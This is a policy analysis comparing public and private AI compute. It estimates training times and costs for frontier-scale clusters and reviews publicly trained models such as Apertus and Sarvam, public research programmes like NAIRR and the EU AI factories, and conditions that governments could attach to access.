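Even with an entire public supercomputer to themselves, most developers would remain far from the frontier. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world was Summit, which the US government had built for scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips owned by the private company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's computing power.

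### Five hundred supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, traced this change for Epoch AI through about 500 machines that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They found machines through the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and by searching the web for announcements, using a language model to pick out names and chip counts. They then checked each candidate by hand. A machine qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading machine. They calculated computing power from the chips' rated speeds.

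Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and the rest belonged to partnerships. The computing power of leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of leading public machines grew 1.9-fold. The ratio of company to public computing power at the top therefore grew about 1.42-fold a year (2.7 ÷ 1.9), which doubles it in about two years.

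In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus. If the two growth rates held, the gap would grow from four and a half times to nine times by early 2027 and eighteen times by early 2029. The rates are uncertain, and across the study's 90% intervals the gap could take anywhere from about fourteen months to more than five years to double.

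The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80%. Public bodies can also use chips they don't own by renting them from companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, costs more than most academics can afford.

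Britain's plans show how hard it is for public compute to catch up with private compute. The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year, which is close to the historical rate for public machines. If the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year over the same period, their computing power would increase more than 140-fold.

### What the leading developers use

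A frontier developer uses many machines at once, so the size of its largest machine understates its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It estimates about 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory, and about 600,000 for xAI. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other services.

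Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips come to about 0.3% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and during 2025 it added the equivalent of an Isambard-AI about every day and a half, or of Europe's JUPITER about once a week.

Those figures are a year old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have data centres drawing five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Since newer chips do more with the same electricity, that suggests roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, which would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents.

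### How long one training run would take

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The training time in seconds is that total divided by the chips' combined sustained speed in FLOP per second.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of peak speed.

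The right peak speed to use depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chip makers advertise higher speeds for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers than for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 16 bits, the study's figures for Colossus work out to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. Isambard-AI's chips are from the same generation and about as fast. The faster versions of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

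For Isambard-AI:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.3 years

For 100,000 Blackwell chips:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 58 days

The table applies the same sum to the European machines, counting each H100-equivalent as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Machine | Size | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | 7.3 years |
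| JUPITER | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7 years |
| Large EU gigafactory at opening | 40,000 H100-equivalents | 1 year |
| Large EU gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 145 days |
| Cluster of Blackwell chips | 100,000 chips | 58 days |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine and that nothing breaks. A public operator would have to turn away every other user until the training run finished. The gigafactories' operators will not have to guarantee public users even a single large block of chips. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could shorten all the times, but it would not close the gap between the machines.

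OpenAI has already trained a model at the scale of the last row. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reports that the company used more than 100,000 chips in Texas for the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They were Blackwell chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). If the run used 100,000 of them for 58 days at 40% of peak performance, it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

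Isambard-AI could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in those 58 days, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but a training run of that size would no longer put its owner at the frontier.

### The chips in Solstice

Solstice could be the main exception to the widening gap. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* originally announced it with 100,000 Blackwell chips, the same number and type of chips as in the 58-day example. In May 2026, Nvidia executive Ian Buck said Solstice would instead use 100,000 chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*. Those chips are faster, so Solstice should need less than 58 days.

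The advertised speeds are a poor guide to the size of the gap. Buck gave Solstice's power as 5,000 exaFLOPS, or 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, without stating the precision. Across 100,000 chips, that is 5 × 10¹⁶ each, twenty times the Blackwell speed used above. Such a large gain in one generation is implausible at equal precision, so the figure almost certainly refers to 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for running finished models. NVIDIA had earlier advertised 2,200 exaFLOPS for Solstice and the smaller Equinox together, both with Blackwell chips. That is eight times the 16-bit speed per chip.

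Even with the originally planned chips, Solstice would have had the 16-bit computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. No other public project comes as close to OpenAI's total. But Solstice's value to public researchers depends on how the partners divide its computing time.

### Beyond a single run

A government that could finish one large training run would still lack most of what a frontier developer has. If it allowed four times the compute of the main run for experiments and failures, as the chemistry start-up did, it would need nearly eight months on 100,000 Blackwell chips to produce one frontier model, while competitors would already be working on the next one.

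Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the computing power needed for the largest training runs. The spare capacity lets researchers run experiments in parallel and start again after a failure.

Serving users takes about as much compute as research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, when it had around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. A public project could avoid most of the compute needed to serve users by giving its model only to researchers, or by publishing the weights for others to run. But it would then lack the user revenue that lets private developers pay for larger clusters.

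Developers also need people and data. They compete for the few researchers who have experience with very large training runs, and they pay for licensed text and for experts to write training examples. In late 2025 Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, though it already owned more compute than OpenAI rented. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. This suggests that chips alone don't put a developer at the frontier, though the evidence is imperfect because much of Meta's compute served its advertising business.

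The later history of Colossus supports the same conclusion. The first Colossus data centre housed the world's leading machine in early 2025. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a competitor, along with part of the second Colossus site, which xAI was still expanding for its own work.

### What a frontier-scale public cluster would cost

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the cost of 100,000 Blackwell chips and their supporting infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion and that the site needed 300 megawatts, or $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Their projection for a leading machine in June 2026 comes to about $47,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip. A round figure of $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, is therefore a reasonable assumption. They also estimate that a data centre building, with its cooling and electrical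 equipment, costs about $10 billion per gigawatt.

The other figures in the table are assumptions. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff, repairs and user support cost 5% of the hardware price each year. The hardware lasts four years and the building twenty.

| Item | Cost at the start | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
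| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Electricity, 200 megawatts running continuously | – | $0.14 billion |
| Staff, repairs and user support | – | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $7 billion | About $1.7 billion |

Each GPU-hour would cost about $2 if the chips never stood idle and about $2.50 if they stood idle a fifth of the time. Tripling the price of electricity would add about $280 million a year, much less than the yearly cost of replacing the hardware.

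The hardware price could be far off. Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost, and public buyers often get discounts. The table also leaves out interest, researchers' salaries and data. Still, the initial $7 billion is in line with EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4–5 billion for a gigafactory.

A rich country could afford this, but it would be a new kind of commitment. The most expensive government machines in the study, El Capitan and Frontier, cost about $600 million each. Britain plans to spend a little over £1 billion expanding its AI Research Resource, which would pay for about nine months of the cluster in the table. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly thirty times the cluster's yearly cost.

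Replacing the hardware every four years would keep the cluster working but not keep it at the frontier. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a second $5 billion would buy nearly three times as much computing power. The computing power of leading machines has grown 2.5-fold a year, or almost fortyfold in four years. Their hardware costs have risen 1.9-fold a year, so a government that wanted to keep its place would have to spend about $65 billion on the first replacement. That assumes the trend continues, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will easily find enough electricity, since the largest machine in 2030 would need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

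Renting would avoid the wait for construction and the risk of owning outdated chips, but governments would be bidding against frontier developers. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for its share of the two Colossus sites, a price that Epoch AI suspects includes a large premium. In 2026, rental prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May. When prices rise, a research agency with a fixed budget gets fewer hours, and it may get none at short notice.

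### Paying the companies that already dominate

Over two-thirds of the initial $7 billion would go to makers of chips, servers and networking equipment, and most of that probably to Nvidia, one of the large technology companies whose power the public programme is meant to reduce.

Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 officials and experts for *Computing Commons*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They warn that public machines designed for AI can entrench monopolies unless governments also act to change the market, and that vouchers for commercial clouds risk simply subsidising the incumbents. Dependence also extends to software, since programs written for Nvidia's chips rely on its CUDA platform and are hard to move to other makers' hardware.

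Solstice, a public machine, adds to the business of companies that are helping private developers build much larger ones. Its private partners are Nvidia and Oracle, which also supplied the chips and the cloud for GPT-6 Astra. Oracle plans to offer commercial customers clusters of up to 800,000 Nvidia chips, eight times as many as Solstice will have.

Governments outside the United States also depend on American policy. Pilz and colleagues point out that the US government could block the supply of chips to a foreign public project that threatened American dominance in computing. A European cluster built with American chips would give Europe more control over who uses it, but only as long as the United States allowed the sales.

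Defenders of public compute can reply that the big technology companies have different interests. Nvidia dominates chips, the hyperscalers dominate cloud services, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete in models. A public cluster of Nvidia chips strengthens Nvidia, but it also lets a new developer train without handing shares or technical information to a cloud company that builds competing models. This reply holds for a machine that the government controls but not for cloud vouchers, which developers would spend with the hyperscalers.

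Governments can also buy from more than one supplier. The US Energy Department ordered two machines with AMD chips, Discovery and Lux, in the same week that it announced Solstice, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux went into service in November 2026. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) reports that by June AMD had drawn level with Nvidia in supercomputing, where governments are major customers. Public orders probably helped, but AMD is also American, so buying from it does little for European independence.

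The size of the market weakens both the criticism that public compute would entrench Nvidia and the reply that it would give governments power to reshape the chip industry. Epoch AI expects global investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. A single order of $5 billion is about half a percent of that, too little to do much of either.

Davies and Vipra therefore treat public compute as one part of a wider policy. They recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from its design, tying purchases to a plan for the whole computing industry, and acting separately against market concentration. A competition authority that made it easier to switch cloud providers might help a new developer more than a modest public machine would, and at much lower cost to taxpayers.

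### Work that needs far less compute

Much useful AI research takes only a tiny fraction of a frontier training run. Nvidia's Ian Buck described an open model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 papers about nuclear fusion, so that scientists could question it. If each paper has about 10,000 tokens and the model has 30 billion parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

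6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁹) = 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That figure covers only the 1.5 million papers, on the assumption that the model had already learned language from other text. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, the computation would take about 1,900 GPU-hours. A European start-up could get that much from an AI factory's first-come, first-served scheme.

The table compares this with other work. The testing figures assume a quarter of the training speed, because chips are less efficient at generating text. All the figures except DeepSeek's own are estimates for chips like those in Isambard-AI.

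| Work | GPU-hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 questions, with answers of 2,000 tokens | 80 | 1 minute |
| Adapt the same model to 1 billion tokens of specialist text | 290 | 3 minutes |
| Train a model with 30 billion parameters on 1.5 million papers | 1,900 | 20 minutes |
| Train a chemistry model with 7 billion parameters from scratch | 87,500 | 16 hours |
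| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 3 weeks |
| Train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 350 million | 7.3 years |

In practice, a team would run the smaller jobs on a few chips for hours or days. Public machines matter most for the jobs in the middle of the table, which are too expensive for a university department but well within a national computer's capacity. Academic machines are also growing. Horizon, at the University of Texas, was the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States when it opened to its first users in November 2026 (Yarbrough 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

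Safety research often falls in this range. A team can look for dangerous abilities in a model, study its internal workings or try out a new safeguard without training a frontier model of its own, but it does need a capable model to work on. The best models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the frontier, so results from them may well carry over, though some behaviour could appear only in the newest systems. More GPU-hours don't give researchers access to a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights and decides what outsiders may examine.

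## What have publicly provided machines produced?

BLOOM was one of the first large language models trained on a public machine. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 on 384 chips of the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. It had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and anyone could download it. But in Stanford University's HELM tests later that year, it scored well below OpenAI's best models.

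### Apertus

The best-documented successor is Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and released in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

Companies that let people download their models usually don't release the training data. The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data set and copies of the model from different stages of training. It also left web pages out of the training data if their owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if it already had an older copy.

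Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the team's count, about 1/75 of a frontier-scale run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The team used up to 4,096 of Alps' 10,752 chips at once, and the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. Including them, the team estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, these two totals put the cost between about $12 million and $18 million.

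Alps was built for many kinds of science, so its engineers had to adapt it to train large language models. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that early runs sped up and slowed down unpredictably, partly because thousands of chips were reading from disks that could not keep up. The engineers moved the data to faster storage. They also worked around a fault in the chips' driver software and fixed another in the operating system that crashed parts of the machine. Preparing the text made the shared file system less available to other users for a while, and a mass check of website permissions set off alarms at internet providers because it looked like a cyberattack.

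The finished model was well behind commercial models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Apertus 70B scored 69.6%, compared with 87.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 86.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested no closed models, but in March 2023 OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The test conditions differed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Apertus did better in the areas its developers cared about most. It translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did.

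A year after Apertus was released, people had downloaded it more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one user can download a model many times and never run it. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, including in its migration office, and AI Singapore adapted it for South-East Asian languages. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, had not yet used it in a client's project because the model's answers strayed too often from their sources.

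In July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which also takes images and audio as input. In the announcement by CSCS (2026), the centre that runs Alps, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its main selling point is openness, which takes continuing work. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and AIAL, a research group in Dublin, gave the first version's summary an A for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the general information in the new version's summary only about 48% for clarity.

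### Sarvam's models

India's subsidised chips have produced two models by the start-up Sarvam AI. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on compute from the IndiaAI Mission. It has released the weights. The larger model has about 105 billion parameters, but only about 10 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute therefore gives:

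6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a ninth of what Apertus 70B took. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumed earlier for such chips, it would have taken 500,000 GPU-hours, and the smaller model about 160,000 more. The government had promised Sarvam about 18 million GPU-hours. Models of this design use chips less efficiently, but even at a quarter of the assumed speed, the two main runs would have used only 15% of the promised hours. Sarvam may have used the rest for experiments, generating artificial training text, later training or other products, or it may not have received all the hours. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published a breakdown.

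In Sarvam's own tables, its larger model is competitive with others of its size, but it did worse in an outside evaluation. Sarvam reports a score of 90.6% on MMLU, against 90.0% for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger model 18 points on an index that combines several difficult tests, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120B and 23 for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Sarvam's model scored 1.5% on a test of operating a computer through typed commands, against GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5%, but it beat GLM-4.5-Air on the index's measure of agentic tasks.

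Sarvam claims a clear lead in Indian languages, with its larger model winning about 90% of comparisons with other models. The company designed the test itself: it translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the answers. The result is plausible, because few other developers put much effort into Odia or Santali, but an independent test with human speakers would be better evidence.

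| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2022 | September 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Compute | Public machine in France | Public machine in Switzerland | Private chips, subsidised by India |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | About 105 billion, 10 billion active |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Training compute in FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About 7 × 10²³ |
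| Published | Weights, code, part of the data | Weights, code, data, intermediate versions | Weights |

Sarvam's model scored 21 points higher than Apertus on MMLU, though its main training run used far less compute. The two teams ran the test differently, which may explain some of the gap. But Sarvam also trained its model to reason at length before answering, by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention that most of Apertus's competitors had this kind of training and Apertus did not. The Swiss team also used only openly available data. So methods and data probably mattered more than the number of GPU-hours.

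### How far they are from the frontier

None of these models was near the frontier. When version 4.0 of the index came out, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Sarvam's score of 18 probably comes from the same version. By July 2026, six developers had models that scored above 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), though the index may have changed by then.

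Artificial Analysis lists no score for Apertus. The nearest substitute is an estimate from Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company. He told Swissinfo that when Apertus launched, it was about two years behind the best American models. Artificialy likes Apertus and uses it for clients, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

### Research on the American pilot

Most public compute goes to projects much smaller than these. By 2026, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) had supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students across every state, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that the pilot had supported about 250 projects after its first year, and that most active users were graduate students. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, is one of the pilot's partners.

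Researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by then. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculate that the pilot's computing power equalled roughly 5,000 H100s. Running continuously, that many chips would supply about 44 million GPU-hours a year, less than half of what researchers requested. The hours were free, as they were for the British start-ups, so the true shortage was probably smaller.

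These figures measure inputs. For results, the National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly offers examples. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a Cornell University project that tested whether AI systems could tie and untie knots by looking at pictures of ropes. The systems managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at a leading AI conference, so the grant led to respectable research. But NSF chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how the other 600 projects turned out.

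The pilot appears to have had no independent evaluation. NSF planned its own evaluation for fiscal year 2026, covering either lessons or early outcomes in a single field, such as trustworthy AI or health. It expected to use interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. Those methods can show how researchers used their computing time, but not what they would have done without it.

### Safety research that needs a large machine

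Apertus was also a safety experiment. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. The Swiss team used a training method that skips some tokens, so that the model never learns a passage in full. To test the method, the team added extracts from old books to the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the start of each extract and checked whether the model could continue the text.

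The model reproduced the repeated extracts no better than ones it had never seen. It did closely reproduce 22 of the 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web contains many copies of these works with small differences in layout, so the method skipped different tokens in each copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe this as the first such evaluation at this scale. Outsiders could not have run it on a commercial model, because they would have needed control over its training data from the start.

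Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also require more hardware than a laboratory owns. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, but a standard server with eight H100s has only 640. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with NSF funding, runs large open models on public hardware at the University of Illinois so that researchers elsewhere can read and change the models' internal activity. Sharing one running model is also cheaper than giving each user a server. There seems to be no public count of how much safety research depends on machines like this.

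### How much does compute hold academics back?

Surveys of researchers have had mixed results. The largest, *The Main Resource Is the Human* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2023), surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. They named talent more often than compute, both as a reason for their past successes and as a limit on their future projects. Those who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting more.

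A smaller survey in 2024 found more frustration. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about their hardware, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. The team then showed that some of the shortage is avoidable. It worked out how to train an existing billion-parameter model on four chips in 18 days, where the original developers had used 64 chips for three days.

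The two results are compatible, because a researcher can be unhappy with the hardware and still need a good colleague more. The Georgetown survey also came out months after ChatGPT, and large models have since become central to more fields, but 50 volunteers are too few to show how much opinion has shifted. If most academics are still limited more by talent than by computing power, extra chips would help a minority of heavy users a lot and the rest only a little. A programme could find out which group its applicants belong to by asking how they would spend the same amount in cash.

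### European start-ups and the AI factories

There is even less evidence about companies. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), by the Berlin think tank Interface, uses published information to compare the hardware, partner organisations and regions of the thirteen factories that the EU had selected before October 2025. Universities and research institutes dominated the partnerships. Slightly more than half of the factories had a private partner or one whose role was to support companies, and only three offered introductions to funders. Nine factories each covered at least five industries. Only one, in Stuttgart, concentrated entirely on local strengths, which were engineering and manufacturing.

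Interface concluded that the factories suited public research and medium-sized models better than large-scale commercial AI. That is a reasonable inference from who runs them, but the study has no figures on users or results, and a factory run by a university could still serve companies well. LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany have already helped produce TildeOpen, a model with more than 30 billion parameters from the Latvian company Tilde.

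The think tank Interface interviewed people at ten Polish organisations for *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026). Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. Five of the organisations were start-ups, three in health and life sciences and two in space and defence. Four were industry associations and research bodies, and the tenth was Cyfronet, which is setting up an AI factory in Kraków. The table compares the most common wishes with what Cyfronet planned to offer.

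| What respondents raised | How many of ten | What Cyfronet planned |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compute | 7 | Free access for start-ups and small companies, without taking shares |
| Lack of usable data | 6 | Some prepared data, such as satellite images; a data service shared with other factories was at an early stage |
| Protection of intellectual property | 6 | No claim on users' work; separate storage and computing for each user |
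| Slow or bureaucratic access | 5 | Customers who need the fastest access should use commercial clouds |
| Local human support | 5 | Meetings, telephone help and paid consultations |
| Easy switching to and from commercial clouds | 4 | No standard commitment yet |

The offer matched the wishes fairly well on paper, but it had two large gaps. Poland had not yet settled how to give companies its half of the factory's capacity for free without breaking EU state aid rules. Companies also need data to make use of free chips, and one founder explained that no amount of hardware would help until the data was ready.

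None of the five start-ups was building a large general-purpose language model. Four mainly wanted to train specialised systems and did not see access to a gigafactory as a priority. One had already bought its own machines, because owning them was cheaper than renting and kept its data in-house. Half of the ten respondents rejected the idea that public compute is mainly for training a sovereign European model. They cared about where their data would be stored and who would own the results. Interface thinks most would accept an American cloud that guaranteed the same terms.

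Interface infers from the interviews that there is real demand for public compute. Five start-ups are enough to support that inference, but not to show how large the demand is. Neither of Poland's factories was running yet, so the founders were describing a free service they had never used.

### What can be credited to public compute?

Apertus has the strongest claim to have needed public compute. The Swiss universities had the people and the plan, but a commercial cloud would have charged them well over $10 million for the main run alone, and they would have needed help from engineers who could change the machine's software. Fully open models can also be built without public compute, as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with philanthropic funding, did with OLMo 2. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, less than half the size of Apertus 70B, scored 77.9% on MMLU in the Swiss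 team's tests.

Sarvam probably owes its models to the subsidy too. At $2 per GPU-hour, the promised 18 million hours were worth about $36 million, and the company's main funding round, in late 2023, had raised $41 million. It could hardly have spent nearly all of that on chips. Its previous language model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8 on the index where Sarvam 105B scored 18. Sarvam had trained one model from scratch before, Sarvam-1, but it had only 2 billion parameters. The subsidy seems to have let the company train from scratch on a much larger scale.

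It is much harder to credit public compute with the 600 American projects. Some of those researchers would have rented chips, borrowed them from a company or chosen a cheaper way to study the same question. Public compute may have made their work better or faster, but the pilot's figures don't show whether it did. The same problem will arise with start-ups, because officials try to pick the ones most likely to succeed anyway.

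Programmes could test at little cost whether free computing time improves winners' results. Where reviewers score applications, many of those just above the cut-off will be almost as good as those just below it. An evaluator could follow both groups for two or three years and compare their papers, models, revenue and later funding. If the rejected applicants did equally well, the free hours had mostly saved the winners or their investors money. Such a study needs a few hundred scored applications and a record of the hours each winner used. Britain's Sovereign AI unit could start with the 200 or more applications it already has.

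## Can conditions on access steer what is built?

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations with the most compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. A government that hands out computing time has a little of the same power, because it chooses the users and can require them to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish it, protect it from theft or share the profits.

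A user who could rent chips elsewhere will accept such a condition only if meeting it costs less than the free hours are worth. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, offers grants of time on Isambard-AI. The entry route provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours and the largest science projects can get 1.4 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. At $2 per GPU-hour, the entry grant is worth up to $20,000 and the largest $2.8 million. A security requirement that cost $500,000 to meet would drive away anyone seeking the entry grant, but might be tolerable for those seeking the largest.

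### Reserving capacity for safety research

The simplest way to support a kind of work is to set chips aside for it, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. The UK Government's roadmap mentions evaluating models, analysing frontier risks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because the institute has its own chips, it does not have to compete with start-ups for them, and officials do not have to guess whether an applicant's work is really about safety.

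Reserving even a tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity would provide about 4.8 million GPU-hours, enough to test a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 questions nearly 60,000 times. To work on the leading closed models, the institute also needs access to them, which is harder to get than compute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

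A public programme that reserved hours for safety research by anyone, instead of for one institute, would have to define safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that enforcement would need a meaningful distinction between safety research, capability research and inference. This distinction is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Developers themselves lack good records. For example, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. Applicants would also have a reason to call their work safety research to get the reserved hours.

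### Access to models as well as chips

In 2022, when the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was still a plan, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that academics would increasingly need access to large existing models as well as compute and data. They expected private companies to keep the weights of their best models to themselves, to earn money and to prevent misuse. Outsiders would use these models through an API, which would let their programs send requests to a model on the company's computers.

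They therefore wanted the NAIRR to offer structured access, which lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface without getting a copy. The NAIRR would host some models itself and connect researchers to others hosted by companies. Researchers could use their compute budgets for either. The interface would let them train a model further and, ideally, examine its inner workings. It would also monitor for suspicious use, and researchers would have to apply separately for the models that were easiest to misuse.

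The case rested partly on cost. Anderljung and colleagues looked at a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. They reckoned that it had used at most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that came to $24, which they rounded up generously to $100. About 4,700 students a year were completing AI doctorates at US universities, and with an average stay of four years there would be around 19,000 at any time. Giving each of them enough for five such studies would cost:

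19,000 students × 5 × $100 = $9.5 million

That was about the cost of training Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind had developed in 2021.

The comparison makes structured access look somewhat better than it should, because it uses a very cheap kind of study. Sending prompts to a model shows how it behaves but reveals little about why. The Swiss team could not have done its memorisation experiment with Apertus through an API. Even so, the gap in cost has widened since 2022. A run on 100,000 chips for 58 days takes about 139 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $280 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is nearly $15,000 each for 19,000 students.

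Several of the predictions held. Training costs kept rising, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models. But Anderljung and colleagues underestimated how good downloadable models would remain. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Researchers can therefore use public chips to run models not far behind the frontier, which makes the chips more useful to them than the 2022 argument implied. Anderljung and colleagues also hoped outsiders could analyse a model's inner workings remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric offers this, but with open models.

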